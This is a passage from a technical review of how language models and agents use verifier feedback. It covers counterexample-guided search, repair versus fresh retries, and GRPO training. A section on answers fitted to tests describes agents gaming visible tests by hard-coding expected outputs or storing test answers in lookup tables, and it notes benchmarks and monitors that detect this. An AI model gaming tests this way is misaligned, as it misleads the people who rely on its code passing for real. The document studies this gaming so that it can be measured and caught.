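The learner proposes the upper middle item, and the verifier returns [1, 2, 3, 4], which also eliminates the lower middle item. The learner next proposes the mean of all items. If the verifier returns [0, 0, 2, 3, 4], the midpoint is not eliminated, because it gives the right answer for that list, so the learner has to submit it too before reaching the correct program. That makes four verifier calls instead of five. If the verifier had returned [0, 0, 1, 5] first, that list would have eliminated all four wrong candidates, and the learner would have needed only two calls.

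The saving therefore depends on which counterexample the verifier finds. For a finite set of candidates, Jha and Seshia prove that the method needs at least as many counterexamples as the set's *teaching dimension* to be able to find any program in the set. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples with which a teacher who knows the target could always single it out. In this example it is one, because [0, 0, 1, 5] gives a different result for each candidate. An ordinary verifier doesn't choose counterexamples to single out the target, so the method may need many more.

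Jha and Seshia also ask whether returning the smallest available counterexample helps, which people often prefer when debugging. They prove that, for unlimited sets of programs, a learner can eventually find the same programs with the smallest counterexamples as with arbitrary ones. The result doesn't cover speed, so small counterexamples might still be faster.

### An experiment with 2,187 programs

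*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measured the saving on small programs with four or eight true-or-false inputs. Each program combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. With eight inputs, this takes seven operations. Each operation can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true), so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible programs. Lu used each of them in turn as the target.

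Blind search submitted the candidates in a fixed order until one passed. Guided search followed the same order, but after each failure it received the first input on which the candidate differed from the target, along with the right value. It then skipped any candidate that contradicted an example it had collected. Lu ran both searches on every target in 16 different orders and repeated the comparison with some of the operations locked:

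| Inputs | Operations the search could change | Possible targets | Mean calls, blind | Mean calls, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The 2 nearest the inputs | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All 3 | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | The 4 nearest the inputs | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All 7 | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

Guided search needed at most 35 calls for each of the 2,187 targets. Identifying one program out of 2,187 takes log₂ 2,187, or about 11.1 bits. Blind search gained about 0.01 bits per call, and guided search gained about one bit per call.

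Both searches found every target, as a proposition in Lu's paper guarantees. The proposition assumes a finite list of candidates in a fixed order, a verifier that accepts a candidate exactly when it is correct, and counterexamples that are always true. If the list contains a correct program, guided search returns the same one as blind search and never makes more verifier calls. This follows because a correct program agrees with every true counterexample, so guided search never skips it. Blind search would also submit every candidate that guided search submits before reaching that program.

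The fall from 1,094 calls to about ten overstates the saving in total work. Guided search still went through the list up to the same correct program, checking candidates against its collected examples. Lu's count doesn't include this filtering or the work of computing in advance what every program does. The method is useful when a verifier call takes a lot of time or compute and checking a single example takes little, for example when the full test suite takes an hour.

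The guarantee also depends on perfect feedback and a learner that applies it perfectly. If one test contains a wrong expected value, guided search permanently discards the correct program. A language model reads the counterexample and writes another program rather than eliminating candidates from a list, so the new program may contradict the same counterexample. Lu's experiment involved no language model, so it shows what counterexamples make possible but not how well models use them.

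Feedback also can't find a program that isn't among the candidates. When the search could change only the four operations nearest the inputs, the last operation was always AND. Lu proves that no such program can compute "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are". If the first four are true and the last four false, the right answer is true. But AND, OR and XOR all return false when both inputs are false, so the second half of the program returns false and the final AND does too. To find a correct program, the search had to be able to change the last operation.

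### What theory guarantees

Candidate programs are easy to check against an input and its correct output. Checking them against feedback in ordinary language is harder, because someone has to decide which programs a sentence rules out. Xu and colleagues' theory, which produced the table of bounds in the introduction, assumes that the agent can make that judgment.

In their model the agent never sees a score. It considers a set 𝓗 of hypotheses, each a description of the task complete enough to fix the reward *r*_η(*a*) of every attempt *a* and the feedback *f*_η(*a*) that the attempt would receive. A loss ℓ(*a*, *o*, η), between 0 and 1, measures how badly hypothesis η fits feedback *o* on attempt *a*, with 0 meaning that they are consistent. Xu and colleagues call feedback *discriminative* if there is a constant *C* > 0 such that, for every attempt *a* and any two hypotheses η and η′,

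|*r*_η(*a*) − *r*_η′(*a*)|² ≤ *C* × E[ℓ(*a*, *o*, η′) − ℓ_η^min(*a*)]

where E is the average over the feedback *o* that *a* would receive if η were true, and ℓ_η^min(*a*) is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. Put simply, if η′ is wrong about how good an attempt is, then the feedback on that attempt must fit η′ measurably worse than it fits the truth. For discriminative feedback they prove that

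dim_TE(𝓗, *C*ℓ, ε) ≤ dim_E(𝓡, ε)

where 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that the hypotheses imply. On the right is the *eluder dimension*. It is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain, by more than some fixed amount no smaller than ε, after the agent has seen the rewards of all the earlier ones. On the left is the *transfer eluder dimension*, which is the same except that the agent has seen the feedback on the earlier attempts instead of their rewards. By this measure, then, feedback that reflects the reward never makes a task harder to learn than the reward alone would.

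Explaining a failure can make the task far easier. Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing a hidden string of *L* binary digits. With only pass or fail feedback, learning takes on the order of 2^*L* attempts. If the feedback shows which digits are right, a single failed attempt reveals the whole string, because a wrong binary digit has only one alternative, and so the transfer eluder dimension is 1.

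The guarantee weakens if the agent misreads the feedback. When its judgments of consistency are off by up to Δ on average, the bound on lost reward grows by an amount of order √Δ for every attempt. The transfer eluder dimension can also exaggerate a task's difficulty. It can be infinite for a trivial task if the feedback states the best attempt but reveals nothing about the others.

Xu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the guessing games Battleship and Minesweeper. The model wrote several hypotheses that fitted the feedback so far, proposed the best move under each, and scored every move under every hypothesis. This method earned more reward than having the same model act on a single hypothesis. The feedback was the same, so the gain came from using it better, though this required more calls to the model.

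Other theoretical work suggests that coarse feedback hurts less in some settings. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare data that record a reward after every step of an attempt with data that record only the total. They prove that learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data as the number of steps grows, provided the data cover the steps a good agent would take. The same steps turn up in many attempts, so a regression can estimate how much each one contributes to the total. Similarly, if a lock showed only *how many* digits were right, a person could open it in a few dozen tries by changing one digit at a time and watching the total.

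The yes-or-no lock is different because a right digit earns nothing unless the other three are also right. The amount of data in the theorem is proportional to a coverage factor, which is 10,000 for random tries at this lock because the right code turns up on average once in 10,000 tries. An agent that has to gather its own data faces this problem directly. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some problems in that setting are easy with a reward after each step but not with only a total. Detailed feedback therefore matters most when the reward doesn't reflect partial success and the agent rarely succeeds by chance.

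### Which parts of a message help

A real error message can contain several kinds of information. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) separated some of them using TextWorld, which generates text adventures played by typing commands. They created 50 games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal two steps away. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran it from the start. If the plan failed, the model was given the failed plan and some feedback and wrote another, up to four plans in total.

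In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. Under the most basic policy, the model received only the original error, which gave the number of the rejected command and marked it as not admissible. Another policy put the location and the rejected command into labelled fields. The other two also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, one in prose and the other in labelled fields.

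| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: first plan won | Won within four plans | Llama-3.1-8B: first plan won | Won within four plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| These plus permitted commands, in prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| These plus permitted commands, in labelled fields | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

The list of permitted commands produced nearly all of the gain. Its format hardly affected the number of wins, although the models needed somewhat fewer calls with labelled fields. Qwen won four more games with the location and rejected command, but three of those wins came on the first plan, before any feedback. Wins after a failure rose from 6 to 7 for Qwen and fell from 2 to 1 for Llama.

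Location may still help in other settings. Here, the original error already gave the position of the bad command, and every retry included the rejected plan, so the labelled fields mostly repeated information the model had. The result does fit the theory that when an agent knows only which step is wrong, the number of tries it needs still grows with the number of options for that step. A typed command can take countless forms, and the list cut them to 12.

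The list mainly stopped the models from typing commands that the game didn't accept. With the original error, 35 of Qwen's 36 lost games ended with a rejected command. With the list in prose, only 2 of its 15 losses ended that way. In the other 13, Qwen used permitted commands but didn't reach the goal.

On a subset of 15 games, raising the number of tries from four to eight did not help without the labelled list. Qwen still won 4 games with the original error, and Llama still won 2. With the list, the extra tries took Qwen from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11. But these were not fresh retries, because the model had its failed plan in its context and always chose the most probable next token. Ray and Goyal also ran Qwen three times on 20 games with some randomness. It won 5 or 6 games per run with the original error and 14 to 16 with the labelled list. They did not test starting again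 without the failures in context, so the experiment compares repairs only with other repairs. Both models are small and about two years old.

It is debatable whether the list counts as a diagnosis. In the spork game, it contained part of the answer, since it included "take spork from type 4 chest" and the model won with its next plan, which ended with that command. But the game produced the list from its rules alone, without ranking the commands by usefulness, and the model still had to pick the right one. In the lock example, this falls between showing which digit is wrong and showing its correct value.

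The distinction affects where the result applies. A game can list its legal moves, and a compiler can often list the functions available at some point in a program, but a test suite can't list the programs that would pass it. Critiques raise a similar question, since those in *Seq@K* (2026) clearly beat independent retries only when the critic had seen the grading criteria.

Ray and Goyal also tried their feedback policies on 15 HumanEval programming problems, showing the agent the result of one test for each and keeping the rest for the final score. Qwen's first program passed the visible test on all 15 problems, so the agent never received feedback and every policy scored 14 out of 15. The remaining program had a fault that only a hidden test could detect.

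## Repairing a failed attempt compared with starting again

To find out whether looking back at a failure is worthwhile, researchers have to compare repair with fresh retries that ignore it. Ray and Goyal didn't test them.

### Equal budgets

Suppose a model writes a correct median function on 5% of its attempts. A developer adds a repair loop that returns the test output after each failure, and the model now succeeds within five attempts 20% of the time. Five fresh attempts without feedback would succeed about 23% of the time, so the repair loop does slightly worse than starting again, even though its success rate is four times that of a single attempt.

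Giving both methods the same number of attempts isn't always enough, because a repair usually costs more than a fresh retry. The model has to read the failed program and the feedback, and it may write a diagnosis before it writes any code. Suppose a repair passes with probability *r* and costs *c* times as much as a fresh retry, which passes with probability *q*. If only the next step matters, repair is better value when

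*r*/*c* > *q*

A repair that passes 30% of the time but uses twice as much compute as a new attempt is worth choosing only if the new attempt's pass rate, *q*, is below 15%. The relevant *q* is the pass rate on tasks the model has already failed, which tends to be well below its average over all tasks.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of comparison for repair in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Their system sampled several programs, ran each against the tests, had a model explain each failure, and wrote new programs from the explanations. They counted both first drafts and repairs against the budget, and compared the results with those from the same number of independent programs.

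Whether repair beat starting again depended on how the system divided its budget between first drafts and repairs. The test used 300 problems from APPS, which range from introductory exercises to competition questions. When GPT-4 wrote 10 first drafts per problem and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 independent programs. When it wrote two first drafts and 10 repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of writing 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues think that having more first drafts makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct to be fixed. The trends were the same when they measured the budget in tokens instead of programs.

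The quality of the explanations mattered more than the number of repairs. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two for each. When GPT-4 worked from these, 52.6% of its repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it worked from its own explanations. On competition problems the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. This part of the study doesn't compare repair with starting again or account for the programmers' time, but it does suggest that GPT-4 gained so little by itself because its explanations were often wrong.

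### A placebo for feedback

A typical repair prompt contains the failed program, the news that it failed, and the test output. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these parts in the way that a drug trial separates a drug from a placebo. The experiment used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small coding models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Each model made one attempt at each of the 378 short Python tasks in MBPP+, then up to eight retries at the tasks it had failed. The retries ran under four conditions:

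- **Fresh retry:** the original task alone.
- **Bare notice:** the task, the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
- **Test output:** the task, the failed program, the failing input, and the expected and actual results.
- **Reflection:** the same as test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the number of output tokens in brackets.

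| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh retry | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Bare notice | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| Reflection | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than the first attempt but 6.1 points lower than fresh retries. Fresh retries solved the most tasks at the two smaller sizes, and at 7B the four conditions were too close to separate. Fresh retries also used the fewest output tokens at every size, so a token budget would have favoured them even more.

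Real test output raised scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over the bare notice at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit, but the test output should have had an unfair advantage because it quoted inputs from the suite that decided the score.

Verma attributes this to *anchoring*, a model's tendency to reproduce a failed attempt that it has been shown. To measure it, Verma scored how similar each program's text was to the previous program's, with 1 meaning identical. The score was above 0.95 for between 2% and 14% of fresh retries, and for between 33% and 68% of retries made with the failed program in view. In the example of computing a median, a model that has just seen `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` may return the same line with a new variable name, while a fresh attempt has another chance to start by checking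 for even length.

Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. When Verma added correct solutions for two other tasks to the prompt, the models' first attempts didn't get measurably better or worse. Reflection weakened anchoring, cutting the number of near-identical programs by roughly a third, but at best it matched fresh retries while using 2.5 times as many output tokens.

Verma also tested two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, and found that the penalty for seeing the failed program is smaller for models with better first attempts. It was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Part of this difference arises because a weaker model fails more tasks, so anchoring can spoil more retries. As a share of the tasks each model failed at first, the penalty is about 17% for both the weakest model and Qwen 3B, which solved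 three times as many tasks on its first attempt. It falls to 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for Qwen 7B. The penalty still seems smaller for stronger models, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the two largest.

### Tasks that a model keeps failing

Verma's retries included many tasks that the model could solve with a little luck. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) looked at harder cases, in which one of three even smaller models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) had already failed a task eight times. Each of the 290 cases got four more attempts under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved only if a single program passed both the tests that could supply feedback and a second set that appeared in no prompt.

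| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 26 |
| Its best program so far and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Its best program so far and generic advice | 11 |
| Its best program so far | 8 |

The test results clearly helped. The generic advice had the same layout and number of bullet points, so extra text in the prompt doesn't fully explain the gap between 11 and 26. But the test results only made up for the harm of showing the program. Anchoring on code can't be the whole explanation, because models that saw the failed tests without any program solved 15 cases, also fewer than fresh retries.

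Repair with test results and fresh retries each solved 26 cases, but repair solved more of them early. After two attempts, repair had solved 17 cases and fresh retries had solved 8. Fresh retries solved 11 of their cases on the fourth and last attempt. The counts are small, but they suggest that which method solves more cases can depend on how many attempts are allowed.

It isn't clear why test results helped İşcan's models and not Verma's. The tasks were harder, and İşcan kept the best program so far and showed the model up to six failed tests. Any of these differences could be responsible. The finding is also somewhat fragile, since the advantage of real test results over generic advice reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases.

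### Stronger models

The best evidence for repair comes from larger models. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave four of them up to five attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval. In one run the model saw its last program and the error message, and in the other it started afresh. The smallest model did better with fresh attempts, and the others did at least as well with repair:

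| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by fresh attempts | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh attempts | Tokens, fresh attempts stopping at first pass (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 91,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 83,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 61,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 66,000 |

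Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but the comparison isn't fair to fresh attempts. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-attempt run drew five programs for every problem, including the many that the first program had solved. An agent with a verifier would stop at the first pass in both cases. The last column estimates how many tokens fresh attempts would use if the run had made only as many attempts as the repair loop. By this estimate, fresh attempts use fewer tokens than repair for all four models, because their prompts contain no failed program or error message.

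The two runs also differed in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Repair ran at 0, which always takes the most probable token, and fresh attempts ran at 0.8. Fresh attempts need some randomness, or they would all be the same program, but repair could have used it too. The difference in accuracy therefore can't be attributed to the error messages alone, and for the 70B model it is four problems. The experiment does show that the three larger models were at least as accurate with repair as with fresh attempts, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, like Verma's two smallest models, did better with fresh attempts.

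*Seq@K* used the same temperature for repairs and fresh attempts. It gave four models five attempts at each of 85 programming tasks, with the attempts either independent or made with all earlier programs and feedback in view. The feedback was either just a notice that the previous solution had failed the hidden tests or the details of up to two failed tests.

| Tasks and model | Five fresh attempts | Repair with a bare verdict | Repair with failed tests shown |
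|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro: Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| MBPP Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| MBPP Pro: DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| MBPP Pro: Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| HumanEval Pro: Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| HumanEval Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| HumanEval Pro: DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| HumanEval Pro: Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

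The bare verdict, which tells a model only that its program was wrong, contains no more information than Verma's placebo. Yet it raised Sonnet 4.6's success by 17 points on one set of tasks and 26 on the other, because Sonnet could often find the fault by rereading its program. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8 to 10 points, and Qwen3 Coder Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed. Anchoring also varied widely. Qwen resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek in 6%, while Sonnet and Gemini never did.

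A model's success with fresh attempts is therefore a poor guide to how well it uses feedback. The researchers simulated a developer who picks one of the four models from its results on 10 tasks and then uses it in a repair loop. On HumanEval Pro, when the developer judged the models on five fresh attempts, the chosen model solved 70.8% of new tasks on average. When the developer judged them on three attempts with feedback, the chosen model solved 96.8%, and the trial runs cost less.

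The last column of the table needs some caution because the model saw failed tests from the same suite used to score it.

### When the critic knows the answer

The *Seq@K* researchers also tested models on tasks that call for specialist knowledge, such as reviewing a podcast for ethical problems. A language model grades these answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet, so the verdict is less reliable than a program's. For 30 tasks and five models, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the first answer failed were met by the best later one:

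| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| A bare verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

A critique helped no more than another attempt unless the critic had the grading rubric. Critics with the rubric doubled the repair rate, but partly by passing on requirements that the task didn't state. A user who knows what they want can provide this sort of feedback, but an agent critiquing its own work usually can't.

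Even good feedback can lead to a revision that fixes one thing and breaks another. In the podcast task, GPT-5.2 had to meet 18 requirements and failed four at first. Its next three answers failed three, two and then one. The fifth answer fixed the last problem but broke a requirement that the fourth had met, by proposing rewrites for material it should have escalated to a person, and the run ended without a pass.

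To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. By its labels, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some and 22% none. Many of those that addressed all of it still failed because they broke a criterion that had passed before. This happened much less often in coding than on tasks with many separate criteria. An agent can limit the damage by returning to its best earlier version, as İşcan's repair loop did.

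### Why looking back narrows the search

Models can do worse when they see their earlier attempts than when they start afresh, even though in principle they could ignore those attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared *parallel sampling*, in which attempts are independent, with *sequential sampling*, in which each attempt follows from earlier ones. Parallel sampling did better on competition mathematics and programming, for models that included Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers tested three explanations for the gap.

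One possible explanation for parallel sampling's lead over sequential sampling was that it chooses among several answers, while sequential sampling submits its last. Using the same selection method for both narrowed the gap on programming tasks, because some sequential chains had found a correct program and then revised it into an incorrect one, but it didn't close the gap. When an accurate verifier chose the answers, the gap was often larger.

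Another possibility was that long prompts confuse the model. To test this, the researchers put irrelevant code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of problems per attempt with no extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. This agrees with Verma's finding that solutions to other tasks do no harm.

The remaining explanation was lost exploration, and several measurements supported it. Programs from sequential chains were more alike than programs written independently. The models also reasoned less when earlier answers were in their context. Late in a chain, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning on average. In Qwen3, the researchers found that induction heads, components that copy patterns from earlier text, attended to previous answers whether those were right or wrong.

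These signs show that exploration falls, but not that its fall causes the gap. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of its earlier programs and drew several independent attempts from that same prompt. A single attempt was more likely to succeed with the earlier programs in the prompt than without them, but as the number of attempts grew, those that started from the task alone did better. This matches the timing in İşcan's results, where repair led after two attempts and fresh retries caught up by the fourth.

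Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, describe the problem in terms of *attractors*, sets of answers that a chain of revisions is unlikely to leave. They tested three revision methods with three models on three sets of mathematics and game problems, without verifier feedback. On average, 53.8% of chains had entered an attractor by their fourth step. An attractor is harmless if the answers in it are right, but some chains settled on wrong answers to problems that other chains from the same model had solved.

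To address this, Rance and colleagues switched at random between models from step to step, since a second model may favor different answers. Switching cut the share of chains that were stuck by the fourth step by 21 percentage points. It also reached a correct answer on 3.3 percentage points more problems than the same number of parallel attempts with the same mixture of models. But it made chains abandon correct answers more often, and simple mixtures had lower final accuracy than the strongest model alone. These drawbacks shouldn't matter for an agent with a reliable verifier, because it would stop at the first correct answer, but they didn't test that case.

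Feedback can also help a stalled chain of attempts improve, provided it keeps adding new information. Gu and colleagues first gave the models error messages from a few public tests. Some chains stopped early because their programs passed those tests and failed only the private ones. Others got stuck on one test. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program for its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. When the researchers added errors from the private tests, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-weight model, but not for a 7-billion-weight one. They note that an agent may not have this feedback in real use.

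### Answers fitted to the tests

Test results that help a model fix its program can also help it pass the tests without fixing anything. Suppose the median function has to pass two visible tests, [7, 1, 4] with the answer 4 and [1, 2, 3, 4] with the answer 2.5. The model could game the second test by adding a line that returns 2.5 whenever the input is [1, 2, 3, 4]. It could also return the mean of all the items, which is probably an honest mistake but gives the right answer for both lists. A repair loop that stops when the visible tests pass would accept either program.

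Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, catch both. *SpecBench* (2026) uses them to measure the problem on long programming jobs. Agents develop software against visible tests of individual features, and *SpecBench* subtracts their score on the hidden tests from their score on the visible ones. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but this difference grew as the tasks became more complex. Some agents built features that worked separately but didn't share information. Others stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of writing code to compute them.

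A gap between the two scores doesn't prove that an agent cheated. In its programming experiments, *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows the model at most three tests per problem, and a monitor counts a program as cheating only if it copies values from those tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. İşcan found such gaps even when the models had seen neither set of tests. Fresh retries produced a program that passed the first set in 42 cases, and in 16 of them no such program passed the hidden tests. When the models could see the failed program and its test results, the corresponding figures were 35 and 9, so in this experiment showing the tests didn't lead to more programs that passed only the tests shown.

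Hidden tests work only while the agent doesn't see their results. If it gets error messages from them, as in Gu and colleagues' last experiment, they become visible tests. Even a pass-or-fail result reveals a little, because an agent that retries until the hidden tests pass may end up with a program that fails on cases they don't cover. The safest approach is to use one set of tests for feedback and a separate set for scoring, run once on the program the agent submits. *Seq@K* used a single set for both and told the models not to hard-code the cases they saw, so its highest scores may include some programs that fit only the tests.

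### When repair is the better choice

Repair has a clear advantage when the feedback contains something the model couldn't have known from the task. *Seq@K* started with 100 programming tasks, and in 15 of them the tests called a function whose name appeared nowhere in the instructions. A fresh attempt could pass only by guessing the name. In one of these tasks, the first error message included the missing name, `any_account_below_zero`. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash got the same message and mentioned the mismatch in its fourth attempt, but kept the old name to the end. *Seq@K* left these tasks out of its scores, but many real requests omit details in the same way.

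As that example suggests, the model must also be able to use the feedback. *Seq@K* tested this with fresh and repaired attempts at the same temperature and found large differences between models. A developer can measure in advance, with a few trial tasks, whether a model is good enough for repair to be worthwhile. Training on feedback might make weaker models better at repair, but these experiments used the models without further training.

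Olausson and colleagues found that starting from several different programs also helps, although they tested only models from 2023. The timing in İşcan's and Gu's results suggests repairing once or twice before starting again. This is an inference, since neither study compared such a schedule with using the whole budget on fresh attempts.

Repair probably works better for some errors than for others. Arimbur's models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that failed because they used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined name is easy to correct without changing the rest of the program, whereas a wrong answer may require a different method. But Arimbur didn't report how often fresh attempts solved the same problems, so the advice to repair undefined names and restart after wrong answers is also an inference.

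The case for repair should be strongest on large software projects. An agent may spend hours changing a repository and produce a nearly correct result that fails a test. Fixing one function then takes a small fraction of the work of starting again, so *c* is far below 1 and repair can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. In the experiments on short programs, however, a fresh attempt took less work than a repair.

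There is little direct evidence on whether repairing a failed attempt works better than starting again, and what exists is mixed. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of repair on real Python bugs, cites an experiment in which restricting commercial agents' ability to run tests changed their success rate by only 1.25 points, which was not significant. That suggests test output adds less than developers tend to assume, but the agents could still read and revise their own code, so the experiment doesn't compare repair with starting again. The terminal agents Luo and colleagues studied repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected. Verma, İşcan, Arimbur and *Seq@K* all used short programs for their coding comparisons, and none tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The advantage of repair on whole repositories therefore remains an inference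 from its lower cost.

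## Training a model on pass-or-fail verdicts

Unlike retries and repairs, training on verdicts changes the model's weights, so what made some attempts pass can carry over to new tasks.

### Keeping only the attempts that pass

The simplest method is *rejection sampling*. The developer samples several attempts at each task, discards the failures, and trains the model to reproduce the rest. *Expert iteration* repeats this cycle, each time sampling from the model trained in the previous round. The attempts can also come from another model. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) prepares its starting data by sampling eight answers per problem from a stronger teacher and keeping the shortest correct one.

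A model learns little from hard tasks under rejection sampling. If it attempts each task eight times, a task it solves half the time yields four training examples on average, while a task it solves 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of yielding any. Unless the developer limits the number of examples per task, most of the training data comes from tasks the model already solves often.

Discarding failures can also make the model's answers less varied. For example, there are at least two good ways to write the median function. One checks whether the length is even, and the other averages the items at positions (*n* − 1)//2 and *n*//2, which are the same item when the length *n* is odd. If only the version with the check is among the passing attempts, training raises its probability and, because probabilities add up to 1, lowers the probability of everything else, including the other correct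 program.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on passing attempts alone. The model got better at solving problems on its first attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. Like expert iteration, their procedure used only passing attempts, but it updated the model continuously instead of in separate rounds.

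### Comparing attempts in a group

GRPO uses the failures too. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of *G* attempts.
2. The verifier gives attempt *i* a reward *r*_*i*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward to get the attempt's *advantage*: *A*_*i* = *r*_*i* − (*r*_1 + … + *r*_*G*)/*G*.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make every token of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage, the harder it pushes.

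If the model makes eight attempts at the median function and one passes, the mean reward is 0.125. The passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of +0.875, and each failed attempt gets −0.125.

Every token in an attempt gets the same value, whether or not it affected the result. In the passing attempt, the line `def median(xs):` gets +0.875 although any attempt would have included it. Much of this misplaced credit cancels out when the values are added across attempts. If all eight attempts open with that line, its total is 0.875 − 7 × 0.125 = 0. If the check for even length appears in the passing attempt and in one failure with a different bug, its total is +0.75. GRPO can therefore identify useful steps by comparing attempts, as long as the attempts share steps. On a long software job, two attempts may share almost nothing after the first few commands, and then hundreds of sensible actions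 in a failed attempt keep the same negative value as the one mistake.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use this form:

*A*_*i* = (*r*_*i* − mean)/(standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example the standard deviation is 0.33, so the pass gets about +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If four of the eight attempts had passed, the values would be +1 and −1. Dividing therefore gives more weight to rare passes. Hübotter and colleagues leave the division out of their version because of the bias it introduces.

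The program often takes several training steps on one batch of attempts, with a limit to keep the model from changing too much. For each token, it calculates ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It then maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε (a different ε, often 0.2). With ε at 0.2, once a token from a passing attempt has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the value being maximised.

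### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The task then has no effect on the model, apart from any separate penalty for drifting from the starting weights. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the mean drops to −1 as well.

The probability that a whole group fails is (1 − *p*)^*G*:

| Chance that one attempt passes | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
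|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

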